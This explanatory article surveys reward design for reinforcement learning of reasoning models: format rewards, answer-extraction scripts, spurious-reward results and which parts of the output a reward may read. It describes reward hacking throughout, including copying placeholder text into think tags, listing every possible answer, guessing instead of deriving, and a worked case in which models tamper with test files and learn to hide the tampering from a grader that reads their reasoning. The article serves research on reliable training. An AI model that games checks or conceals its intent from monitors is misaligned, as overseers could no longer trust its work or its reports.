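Xie and colleagues began with looser rules than their final ones and kept finding outputs that exploited them. In one of their puzzles, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight, but there are only four possible answers, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

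The training puzzles had three to seven characters, so each had between 8 and 128 possible answers. If the scoring script accepted a response whenever any of its answer blocks matched, a model could list all eight possibilities for a three-character puzzle and always be marked correct. Xie and colleagues report repeated guessing without proper reasoning, though they do not describe it in this much detail.

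They list seven kinds of bad output and give examples of the rules they added. The table matches each rule to the bad output it would catch.

| What the model did | Rule that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Skipped the thinking and answered directly | Each tag appears exactly once, in the right order |
| Went back to thinking after giving an answer | The same |
| Guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning | The same, and the thinking must contain genuine reasoning |
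| Repeated the question, or wrote "thinking process here" in place of reasoning | The thinking must contain genuine reasoning |
| Put its working inside the answer tags | The conclusion must be readable and easy to extract |
| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | The same |
| Arranged a correct answer so that the script could not extract it | The same |

Some of these behaviors are not reward hacking. A model that formats a correct answer badly loses reward, and one that returns to thinking after answering may have begun its answer too soon, which is how Xie and colleagues explain it. Reproducing the placeholder text is the clearest hack. The prompt used by Xie and colleagues, like R1-Zero's, shows the layout with "reasoning process here" between the think tags, so a model can pass a simple pattern check by copying the instructions almost verbatim.

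Some of the rules are also easier for a program to enforce than others. A program can easily count tags and check their order. It can also reject a known placeholder or a copied question, but it can't use a text pattern to establish that reasoning is genuine, so a model that wrote plausible filler between the tags and then guessed would pass. *Mags-RL* similarly requires a minimum count on one of its reasoning steps to exclude empty or trivial ones, but a model could meet that requirement with filler too.

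Xie and colleagues call the final system "nearly unhackable". They built it by watching the outputs and closing each loophole they noticed, so it may still have loopholes they missed. Their puzzles made cheating harder because each has a single solution that a program can verify. They also recommend prefilling the opening think tag, which made the format much easier for a base model to follow.

Strict format rules did not suit every model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B strongly tended to write Python code blocks, which often conflicted with the required format. Xie and colleagues tried removing the system prompt and penalizing certain text styles, but neither fully solved the problem, and they chose a different Qwen model for their main experiments.

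### A format reward that no output could earn

Open-R1's developers ran into the opposite problem in February 2025, when a model that followed the format could not earn the format reward. They were applying GRPO to the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. These models had been trained on tagged reasoning, but they never seemed to learn to satisfy Open-R1's format reward, while ordinary Qwen and Llama models learned to do so almost immediately.

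In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, lewtun, one of the developers, asked the smallest distilled model "What is 1+1?". The model reasoned, wrote the closing think tag and gave a solution with 2 in a box. When lewtun passed this conversation back through the model's chat template, the reasoning disappeared, because DeepSeek's template keeps only the part of an assistant message after the closing think tag. This saves room in the context during a chat. But lewtun concluded that Open-R1 was applying the template to outputs before scoring them, which deleted the tags that the format reward looked for.

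A later commenter in the thread attributes the problem to prefilling. The reward function received only the model's generated text, without the opening think tag from the prompt, so its pattern was unlikely to match. The commenter suggests prepending the tag to each output before checking it. This fix would fail if the template had already removed the reasoning, since the closing tag would be missing too, so the prefilled tag may have been the actual cause. Either way, the reward posed a third obstacle by also requiring answer tags, which the distilled models do not naturally write.

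Whatever the cause, every output got a format reward of 0. GRPO cancels any reward that is the same for every output, so with a summed reward the accuracy training could continue normally, and the only symptom was a flat line on the format chart. A gated reward like Mistral's would have given every output a total of 0, and the model would have learned nothing, which is a worse failure but much easier to notice.

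The developers eventually let users supply their own chat template. Before then, lewtun had concluded that these models probably did not need a format reward because they already produced the tags.

### Whether a separate reward is needed

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, left out the format reward when training base models. They used R1-Zero's template, but prefilled the opening think tag and added an instruction to put the answer inside answer tags. An output received a reward of 1 if the text between its answer tags matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The base models wrote well-formatted responses with high probability from the start, and the share of compliant responses rose quickly in early training. After a tenth as many training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed, on several benchmarks, a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base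 by the R1-Zero method.

This shows that a separate format term is unnecessary for at least some models, but Hu and colleagues did not remove the incentive to use tags. Their script reads the answer from between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else earns nothing. If $f_a$ is 1 when the answer tags are in place, the reward is

$$R = c \cdot f_a$$

This reward is a gate like Magistral's, but without the 0.1 for format alone, so a wrong answer gets no reward even with the right tags. In the group of four, it would give rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the correct untagged output would score the same as the wrong ones. Hu and colleagues used PPO, so GRPO's advantage calculation does not apply directly.

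Hu and colleagues also argue that complicated reward functions leave room for hacking, whereas a minimal one leaves none. The outputs that Xie and colleagues found support the claim about complicated rewards, since a model has much less incentive to write a placeholder between think tags if the tags themselves earn no reward. The claim about minimal rewards is too strong, because a model can still exploit the way a script extracts the answer by guessing repeatedly, even if only correct answers earn a reward.

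Hu and colleagues also used only models from the Qwen2.5 family. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that Qwen2.5 base models are unusually good at following instructions, which they attribute to the large amount of synthetic text in the models' pre-training data. A result that depends on the base model writing the tags from the start might not carry over to other families.

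Suppose a model solves a question 30% of the time and, independently, writes the answer tags 1% of the time. Only 0.3% of its outputs are both correct and tagged, so about 5% of groups of 16 contain a rewarded output. In the other groups every output scores zero, and the model learns nothing from them. Giving a reward of 0.1 for the format alone, as Mistral does, raises the share of groups with a rewarded output to about 15%, because tagged wrong answers now count. If the model writes the tags 80% of the time, however, about 99% of groups contain a correct tagged output, and the format reward is hardly needed.

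SimpleRL-Zoo trained ten base models from several families and found that a rigid format reward discouraged exploration, particularly in models that were poor at following instructions. It lowered the performance these models eventually reached and often led to overthinking. This is evidence against the expectation that a separate format reward helps most with base models that rarely use the tags.

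Most of a weak model's correct solutions are untagged, and a strict format reward scores them no better than nonsense. It favours the few outputs that happen to have the right format, regardless of how good their reasoning is. The model may then settle on a narrow style that satisfies the format before it has found good ways to solve the problems.

The SimpleRL-Zoo group instead gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format term. They also gave the weaker models simpler prompts, since complex ones often made their training unstable. Llama-3.1-8B's average score over a set of maths benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0, and DeepSeek-Math-7B's rose from 11.3 to 29.2. However, a reward for correctness alone does not guarantee readable output. Mistral-7B-v0.1 improved from 5.3 to 18.6, but many of its responses reached the length limit, and when the researchers read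 them they found incoherent text in several languages.

The paper's example of a rigid format is the requirement to put the final answer in a box, so the finding does not directly concern think tags. The mechanism should apply to any wrapper that a model rarely produces unprompted. It would apply more to a penalty or a gate than to a small bonus that still lets untagged answers earn the accuracy reward, as in the last row of the table.

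Teaching the format before reinforcement learning avoids the dilemma. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, did this for a more demanding layout, in which the model reasons for a while, writes a summary between summary tags, and then continues from the summary without seeing the earlier reasoning. They first fine-tuned their models on existing solutions rewritten in this layout. During reinforcement learning, a solution ends as soon as the model produces an invalid round, and a program then checks the final output. The reward is

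$$R = c \cdot \left(1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{\varphi}\right)^2\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds and $\varphi$ the maximum, which they set to 5. There is no format term, and the design makes one largely redundant. A model that breaks the format loses its chance to finish the problem, so it normally loses the accuracy reward as well.

Yan and colleagues write that the "cold-start stage teaches format; reinforcement learning teaches strategy", and one of their experiments supports this. They replaced the model's summaries with another model's. After fine-tuning alone, the replacement raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 29.5% to 32.4%, so the model had learned where to put summaries but not how to write very good ones. After reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. The model's own summaries had become more useful to it, although the reward never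 scored them directly.

SimpleRL-Zoo found that fine-tuning on conventional instruction data before reinforcement learning limited later exploration and reduced final performance. The long reasoning traces that Yan and colleagues used may do less harm, but developers have to obtain them and convert them for every new layout.

DeepSeek also wanted the tags to make the reasoning easier to analyse, and benchmark results cannot show that a format reward is unnecessary for that purpose. Hu and colleagues' scoring rule gives full credit for a correct answer between answer tags, even if the output omits the closing think tag. Their models mostly used the full layout anyway, probably because the prompt asked for it and the base models followed instructions well.

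A commenter in the Open-R1 thread reports training SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small Hugging Face model, with both accuracy and format rewards. With a warm-up period at the start of training, the model learned both. Without one, it learned the accuracy reward faster, but the format reward stayed at zero and the model never adopted the template. This is one informal report, and a bug could have contributed, but the result is consistent with how an all-or-nothing format reward works. A model that never produces a complete set of tags never gets an advantage for doing so, and therefore can't learn from the reward. Partial credit for each tag might help.

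Hu and colleagues are right when the model already writes the tags often, whether from pre-training or a cold start, and the grader uses them to find the answer. In that case, a separate format reward adds little and gives the model something else to exploit. The warning in SimpleRL-Zoo matters more for a base model that rarely writes the tags, and the safer choices there are a simple prompt, a lenient grader or some fine-tuning first. A separate format reward is worth having when a later program or a human reader depends on the boundary between reasoning and answer but the accuracy check does not. The reward should have a small weight, and untagged answers should still be able to earn the accuracy reward until the model has learned the format.

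## Answer rewards: extracting the answer and what the score gains show

An accuracy reward depends on a script that finds the model's answer in a long output and checks whether it is right. The script sometimes makes mistakes, and a model in training adapts to whatever the script accepts. A higher score may mean that the model solves more problems or that it has learned to write its answers where the script looks for them.

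### From output to reward

Take a question from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, use as an example. It asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form, which is $3\sqrt{13}$. A typical script grades an output in four steps:

1. Find the answer span. In R1-Zero's layout this is the text between the answer tags. In later layouts it is everything after the closing think tag.
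2. Extract the value. The span may contain a whole solution, so the script looks for a marker around the final value, usually a box.
3. Normalise the value. The script removes dollar signs, spaces and units, then parses the rest as a mathematical expression.
4. Compare the result with the reference answer and return 1 or 0.

For a programming problem, the script extracts the code and runs it against tests instead of normalising and comparing a value.

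In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) extract the boxed value and check it with two open-source libraries, Math-Verify and SymPy. SymPy does algebra, so it can confirm that $\sqrt{117}$ and $3\sqrt{13}$ are equal. Other graders allow some numerical error. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) accept numeric answers within 5% of the reference when they evaluate models on science problems. This tolerance suits a physics problem with rounded constants, but it would also accept 195 for a counting problem whose answer is 200.

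Answer tags mark a region of text, which may be a sentence or a page long. A box, written `\boxed{}` in the typesetting language LaTeX, marks a single value, so the script doesn't have to pick one number out of a sentence. The script still has to count curly brackets, because a fraction inside the box has its own, and a search that stopped at the first closing bracket would return only part of the fraction.

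A box can also appear anywhere in the output, including the reasoning, so a script that looks only for a box doesn't reward the model for using the tags. Developers can require both by accepting a box only inside the answer span.

### Two correct answers that earn nothing

Suppose a model works out between its think tags that the coordinates differ by 6 and 9, and that $\sqrt{36+81} = \sqrt{117} = 3\sqrt{13}$. It then writes "$3\sqrt{13}$ units" between its answer tags. A script that compares the answer with the reference character by character rejects it because of the word "units".

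Normalisation solves this problem but creates others. If the model had answered $\sqrt{117}$, an algebraic comparison would accept it, even though the question asked for the simplest form. If it had answered 10.8167, an exact comparison would reject it, but a comparison with a tolerance would accept it.

Now suppose the model writes the same working but puts only "The distance follows from the formula above" between its answer tags. A script that reads only the answer span finds no value and returns 0, although the reasoning contains $3\sqrt{13}$. Searching the whole output would give this response credit, but it would also reward a response that reached $3\sqrt{13}$ in its reasoning and then gave $3\sqrt{15}$ as its answer.

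These rejections can make an accuracy reward act as a format reward. If four outputs all solve the problem but two are rejected for adding "units", the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update then teaches the model to leave out "units" but nothing about calculating distances.

To separate the two effects, let $s$ be the share of questions the model solves and $e$ the share of those solutions that the script finds and accepts. If the script never accepts a wrong answer, the measured accuracy is $m = s \cdot e$, and the gain from training is

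$$m_1 - m_0 = (s_1 - s_0)\, e_1 + s_0\, (e_1 - e_0)$$

where 0 stands for before training and 1 for after. The first term is the gain from solving more questions and the second is the gain from getting solutions accepted. A model that always solves 60% of the questions, but whose accepted share rises from half to all, doubles its score from 30% to 60% without solving anything new.

Even $s$ is not a pure measure of ability, because the prompt affects whether a model tries to solve the problem at all.

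### What a template does to an untrained model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested six base models with three prompts. The first was R1-Zero's template with the opening think tag prefilled. The second was the Qwen-Math template, which uses chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. The third was the question alone. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, two Qwen2.5 models specialised in maths (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B), Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

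"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" first gave each model 500 maths questions and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with R1-Zero's template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of all the models when there was no template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template and fewer with R1-Zero's.

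Liu and colleagues then measured the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five maths benchmarks. The table gives the average scores in percent, including those with a traditional prompt containing four worked examples.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
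| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model scored 14.4 percentage points higher with the bare question than with the worked examples, a relative improvement of about 60%. With R1-Zero's template, it scored almost zero. The weights were the same in every row, so the low score doesn't mean the model had lost its mathematical ability.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training data included questions joined directly to their answers, because Qwen's developers used data from chat models at that stage. A bare question would then look like the start of a pre-training document, but a question in R1-Zero's template would not. If they are right, the models released as base models had already received something close to supervised fine-tuning.

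Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the three prompts. They used Dr. GRPO, their variant of GRPO, which doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40%.

The apparent benefit of training therefore depended mostly on the starting prompt. The trained model scored about 32 points higher than the untrained model did with R1-Zero's template, but only about 7 points higher than the untrained model did with the bare question. Roughly 25 of the 32 points were therefore performance the model had lost when given the template. The scores don't show how much of this recovery came from writing answers the script could read and how much came from attempting the problems properly again, but neither is new mathematical ability.

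Results from different sets of training questions support this reading. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K's school maths problems gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test problems. These problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition maths, so training probably made it use what it already knew more reliably. With R1-Zero's template, where training had more to repair, a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score.

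Llama-3.2-3B, which had little mathematical ability to recover, barely improved when Liu and colleagues trained it with R1-Zero's template. It did much better after further pre-training on mathematical text.

### Rewarding the box and nothing else

Shao and colleagues isolated the format more directly by removing correctness from the reward. In one arm of their experiment, a response earned 1 if it contained at least one non-empty box and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained 13.8 points with this reward, compared with 29.1 points when the reward used correct reference answers.

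In the other arms, rewarding answers that matched a known wrong label raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4.

These gains mostly did not carry over to models outside the Qwen family. The two versions of OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct reference answers, and the instruction-tuned version got worse with the format reward. The Llama 3 models also generally did not benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness. These models can learn to box their answers just as easily, so learning to do so cannot by itself add 13.8 points on every model.

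Shao and colleagues attribute much of the Qwen gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of those responses right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with each of the rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90% at some point. At the same two accuracies, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points. Forcing each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points to Qwen's score without any training, but cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

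To test the explanation, they rewarded a box only in responses without the word "python". The format reward then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that the box mattered mainly because rewarding it happened to increase code reasoning. However, the new reward also discouraged the model's most successful method, and the resulting loss could have hidden a real gain from better formatting.

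Random rewards raise scores because of how GRPO clips updates. The advantages average out to zero, so without clipping they would push the model in no consistent direction. But GRPO limits the change in each token's probability in proportion to that probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the gain is cut off, while a token at 90% would reach 100% before it hit the limit. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already did. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the consistent rise disappeared and scores in individual runs went up or down by chance.

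Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same bias in a much simpler setting. Given a choice between two equally good options, GRPO favoured whichever one the starting policy had preferred, while REINFORCE, the standard method, did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training under random rewards as mostly changing how varied the outputs are, and finds that the updates do little to exploit information in the reward.

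The starting score of 49.4% is also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including this one, and argued that most had under-reported the models' performance before training. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could recover much of the gain without changing any weights. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original paper, puts the disputed baseline at 64.3%.

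The format-only arm ended at 63.2%, which is no gain over the higher baseline. The arm with correct answers ended at 78.5%, still a gain of about 14 points. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the Qwen-Math template and 69.0% on the bare question, so deleting the template raised the score more than format training did. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text improved the untrained model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

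Memorised test questions may account for some of the remaining gain. On AIME 2024, the format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.3 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which came out after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested random rewards, along with an inverted reward given only for wrong answers, and attributes unreliable results to data contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes certain layers of the network as switching the model from reasoning to memorisation. It treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This is a strong assumption, because a model can also start solving a question by reasoning better.

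In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that large gains on Qwen models can arise from random rewards without reflecting "genuine capability improvements". Rewarding correct answers produces larger gains, and in more model families.

### R1-Zero's rise on AIME 2024

R1-Zero is the best evidence against the sceptics. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

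How much of the 62.3-point gain could be format learning depends on how many of the base model's correct solutions the script rejected at the start, which the accuracy curve doesn't show. If the script always accepted the trained model's correct answers, the formula above splits the gain as follows.

| Share of the base model's correct solutions accepted | Share of questions it really solved | Points due to format |
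|---|---|---|
| All | 15.6% | 0 |
| Half | 31.2% | 15.6 |
| A third | 46.8% | 31.2 |
| A fifth | About 78% | Practically all |

If formatting explained the whole gain, DeepSeek-V3-Base must have solved almost four-fifths of the problems before training and lost four out of five of those solutions to bad formatting. That is very hard to believe, because GPT-4o, a finished chat model that presumably had little trouble stating its answers, solved only 12% of the same competition. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's template made DeepSeek-V3-Base answer more questions, so the near-zero starting score they saw in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor guide to this model.

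The timing is also evidence against format as the main cause. Models learn simple formats quickly, and in Shao and colleagues' experiments most rewards brought significant gains within 50 steps. R1-Zero was still making large gains after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek raised the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some of that jump may have come from responses that had previously been cut off before the answer, but running out of tokens before finishing a problem is a limit on reasoning length rather than a formatting error.

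Format may account for 10 or 15 points of the gain, but much more seems unlikely. The rest is not necessarily new ability. Training may have made the model reliably produce solutions that the base model found only occasionally, which is how Shao and colleagues interpret reinforcement learning at the smaller scale of open-source projects. That would be a real improvement for a user who gets one attempt. Some AIME 2024 questions may also have been in the pre-training data, since the exam took place about a year before R1-Zero's release.

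Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in its solutions before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used these words more often, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. These findings undermine a popular account of how R1-Zero improved, based on the "aha moment" DeepSeek reports during training, when the model began to write "wait" far more often.

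The growth in its response length is ambiguous too. GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which can make wrong answers longer without benefit. Training with Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers while maintaining benchmark accuracy.

### Training on many templates

If a model has only adapted to one format, its advantage should shrink when the format changes. PrAg-PO, a method from Lu and colleagues, makes this testable by mixing many templates in a single training run. They used 13 templates for two models and 35 for a third. Some templates use think and answer tags, some leave the reasoning free-form and use a boxed answer, some add a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and some have the model check its work between check tags.

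For each question, the software picks a template at random and uses it for the whole group of outputs, so GRPO never compares outputs written for different formats. Each template has its own format reward. For templates without format rules, this reward is always 1, which cancels within the group.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over five maths benchmarks. DAPO is another variant of GRPO, with looser clipping for increases in probability.

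| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.9 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.2 | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

Liu and colleagues measured the 33.1 in the first row on bare questions, so the 12-point gain there does not come from a template that lowered the model's initial score. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also scored about the same whichever template Lu and colleagues used to test it. A model that had only learned to put its answer where one script searches for it would not score so evenly across templates. This is good evidence that the gain goes beyond format, though the gain is smaller than the usual before-and-after comparisons suggest.

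The score gain does not prove better reasoning in general. All three models come from the Qwen family or were distilled into it, and Lu and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks, which inflates the scores of every trained model in the table. A gain from memorised questions would also persist after a change of template.

When Lu and colleagues kept the templates but rewarded only accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B largely ignored the instructions and reasoned in free form. Its accuracy was consistently lower and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps, whereas the model trained with format rewards kept improving for more than 2,000. The format rewards kept the outputs varied enough for training to continue, though a separate format reward may be redundant for a single familiar layout.

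### Right answers by the wrong method

Even a perfect extraction script does not show how a model reached its answer. Ren and colleagues use the term "solution hacking" for reaching a correct answer by guessing, searching through candidates or extrapolating from a few cases when the problem called for a derivation. They found it in 2.2% of solutions to common maths problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. Across the frontier models they tested, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct came from solution hacking.

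Counting only correct answers reached without a shortcut can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 scored 48.1% on final answers and Kimi K3 scored 46.9%, but under the stricter count GPT-5.5 fell to 38.0% and Kimi K3 to 41.7%.

These rates come from an automatic judge, which Ren and colleagues compared with labels from PhD-level experts on 300 solutions. They describe the rates as lower bounds because the judge detected only 61% of the hacks that the experts identified. But the experts labelled 35.2% of the solutions as hacked and the judge flagged 32.4%, so at that detection rate about a third of its flags were false positives. The reported rate could therefore be too high for a model that rarely takes shortcuts.

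The researchers also told a model not to use shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. On a set of hard maths problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model abstained on 27.3% of the questions. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Most of the lost score had come from shortcuts, but the model also produced fewer legitimate solutions.

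Whether a shortcut is a fault depends on what the score is for. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size at about 200,162 by taking the sixth root, then tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. They consider this a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the answer is right, and many mathematicians would have done the same.

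In the stronger cases, the model guesses a formula or checks a candidate without ruling out the alternatives. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing its answer. If a guess like that is correct, an accuracy reward gives it the same score as a full derivation.

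## Which part of the output the reward may read

The reward scope is the spans of the output that the reward function may read. A developer who wants a full derivation to score higher than a lucky guess could include the reasoning in that scope as well as the answer. Developers disagree about whether to do this, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well.

### Ungraded reasoning still changes in training

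Let $R(q, r, a)$ be the reward for reasoning $r$ and answer $a$ to question $q$. The reasoning lies outside the reward scope if replacing it never changes the reward:

$$R(q, r, a) = R(q, r', a) \quad \text{for all } r, r'$$

Training still changes such reasoning, because the gradient covers the whole output. If the first $n$ of the output's $T$ tokens are reasoning and the reward depends only on the answer, the gradient of the expected reward is

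$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(q,a) \left( \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\partial \theta} + \sum_{t=n+1}^{T} \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\partial \theta} \right) \right]$$

The reward multiplies both sums, and the first runs over every reasoning token. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on maths and open-ended requests, summing their GRPO objective over all the tokens of each output. On open-ended requests, their reward model receives only the question and the answer.

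To see which reasoning this favours, average the reward over the answers that the model might write after a given $r$:

$$V(r) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r)}\left[R(q,a)\right]$$

The first sum then contributes $\mathbb{E}_r[V(r)\,\partial \log \pi_\theta(r \mid q)/\partial\theta]$. Training makes reasoning more probable if the answers that follow it score above average. Two pieces of reasoning that lead to equally good answers have the same $V$, so the reward does not favour either, however differently they are worded. If the reward function also reads $r$, the wording can raise or lower $V$ even when the answers are equally good.

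Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests, and four outputs all pass by tampering with the test file. Two plan the tampering openly in their reasoning, and the other two don't mention it. A reward for passing the tests gives all four a 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. If a grader reads the reasoning and gives 0 to any output that mentions tampering, the advantages become −1 for the two that mention it and +1 for the two that don't. The update teaches the model to tamper without mentioning it. An honest solution in the same group would also get a positive advantage, but no larger than the one for unmentioned tampering.

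A developer could mask the reasoning by dropping the first sum from the update. The model would then no longer learn which reasoning leads to good answers, which is the main purpose of training a reasoning model. The reasoning would still change, because the second sum updates the weights that produce both spans.

R1-Zero's reasoning changed considerably during training, although its rewards checked only the final answer and the tags. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during training. Three experts chose the words. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Some of the rise may be due to longer outputs, which have more room for every word.

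### The different scopes of DeepSeek-R1's rewards

DeepSeek based R1's rewards on different parts of the output. It computed the helpfulness reward on the final summary only and the harmlessness reward on the entire output. A third reward depended on which language the reasoning was written in.

For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The helpfulness reward covered only the summary, but in a run that *DeepSeek-R1* presents as an example of reward hacking, it kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, fell. This is consistent with the gradient argument, because a flawed reward for summaries also favours whatever reasoning tends to precede the summaries it overrates.

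DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to score each response individually. The aim was to catch harmful content anywhere in the response. This makes sense when users can see the reasoning, because dangerous instructions there would reach them even if the summary contained a refusal. However, a model can also improve its score by leaving a worrying thought out of its reasoning and acting on it anyway.

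Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching reward model scored the response. The helpfulness set had 66,000 prompts and the safety set had 12,000, so the safety reward model could read the reasoning on about 15% of the general prompts.

The language-consistency reward applied far more widely, to reasoning and general data alike. DeepSeek introduced it because R1's reasoning tended to mix languages, and simply added it to the rest of the reward:

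$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The script counts only the words in the chain of thought. If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.9, only 0.1 below the maximum. But GRPO can magnify that difference, as it does with a small format reward. If every output in the group is correct and properly tagged, and only this one mixes languages, it gets the same advantage as the only wrong answer in a group would.

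DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had distilled from R1. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Performance with the reward was about the same on a maths benchmark and slightly lower on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

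The experiment covers one small model, but it is useful evidence against leaving the reasoning out of the reward entirely. An answer-only reward does nothing to keep the reasoning legible, and in this experiment the reasoning became less legible. Rewarding the number of words in the right language is also fairly safe, because the score does not depend on whether the reasoning reveals or conceals a shortcut.

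Zeng and colleagues' length penalty also reads the reasoning without evaluating its content. When they trained on open-ended requests, their model tended to write longer and longer answers instead of reasoning more. They therefore penalised the difference $d$ between the number of tokens in the answer and in the reasoning. There is no penalty up to $d = 512$, and above that it is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{512 - d}{1536}$$

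until it reaches −1 at $d = 2048$. An answer of 1,000 tokens after 100 tokens of reasoning gets −0.25, which doubles to −0.51 after weighting. The quality score it competes with runs from −5 to 5. The model can avoid the penalty by shortening its answer or by extending its reasoning, and filler would extend it as well as thought would.

### Grading the reasoning for quality

*SAIL-RL* goes much further and grades the content. Its developers, at ByteDance's Douyin and the National University of Singapore, train models that answer questions about images. They argue that answer-only rewards reinforce flawed reasoning whenever it happens to reach the right answer. Their reward is

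$$R = 0.9\, R_{\text{judge}}\, R_{\text{think}}\, R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\, R_{\text{format}}$$

Before answering, the model has to state whether the question needs detailed reasoning, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if that decision matches a label for the question's difficulty. $R_{\text{answer}}$ scores the answer. For $R_{\text{think}}$, a Gemini model makes three yes-or-no checks and the program averages the results:

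- The reasoning sets the problem up properly and contains no contradictions, calculation errors or fallacies.
- Its claims agree with the image, the question and, where neither settles the matter, general knowledge.
- The reasoning fully justifies the final answer.

A well-formatted output with a correct decision and a correct answer scores 1.0 if it passes all three checks, 0.7 if it passes two and 0.1 if it passes none. The paper compares the product to a logical AND gate that gives a reward only when everything is right. The formula is more lenient, because a model that invents a fact in its reasoning loses only 0.3.

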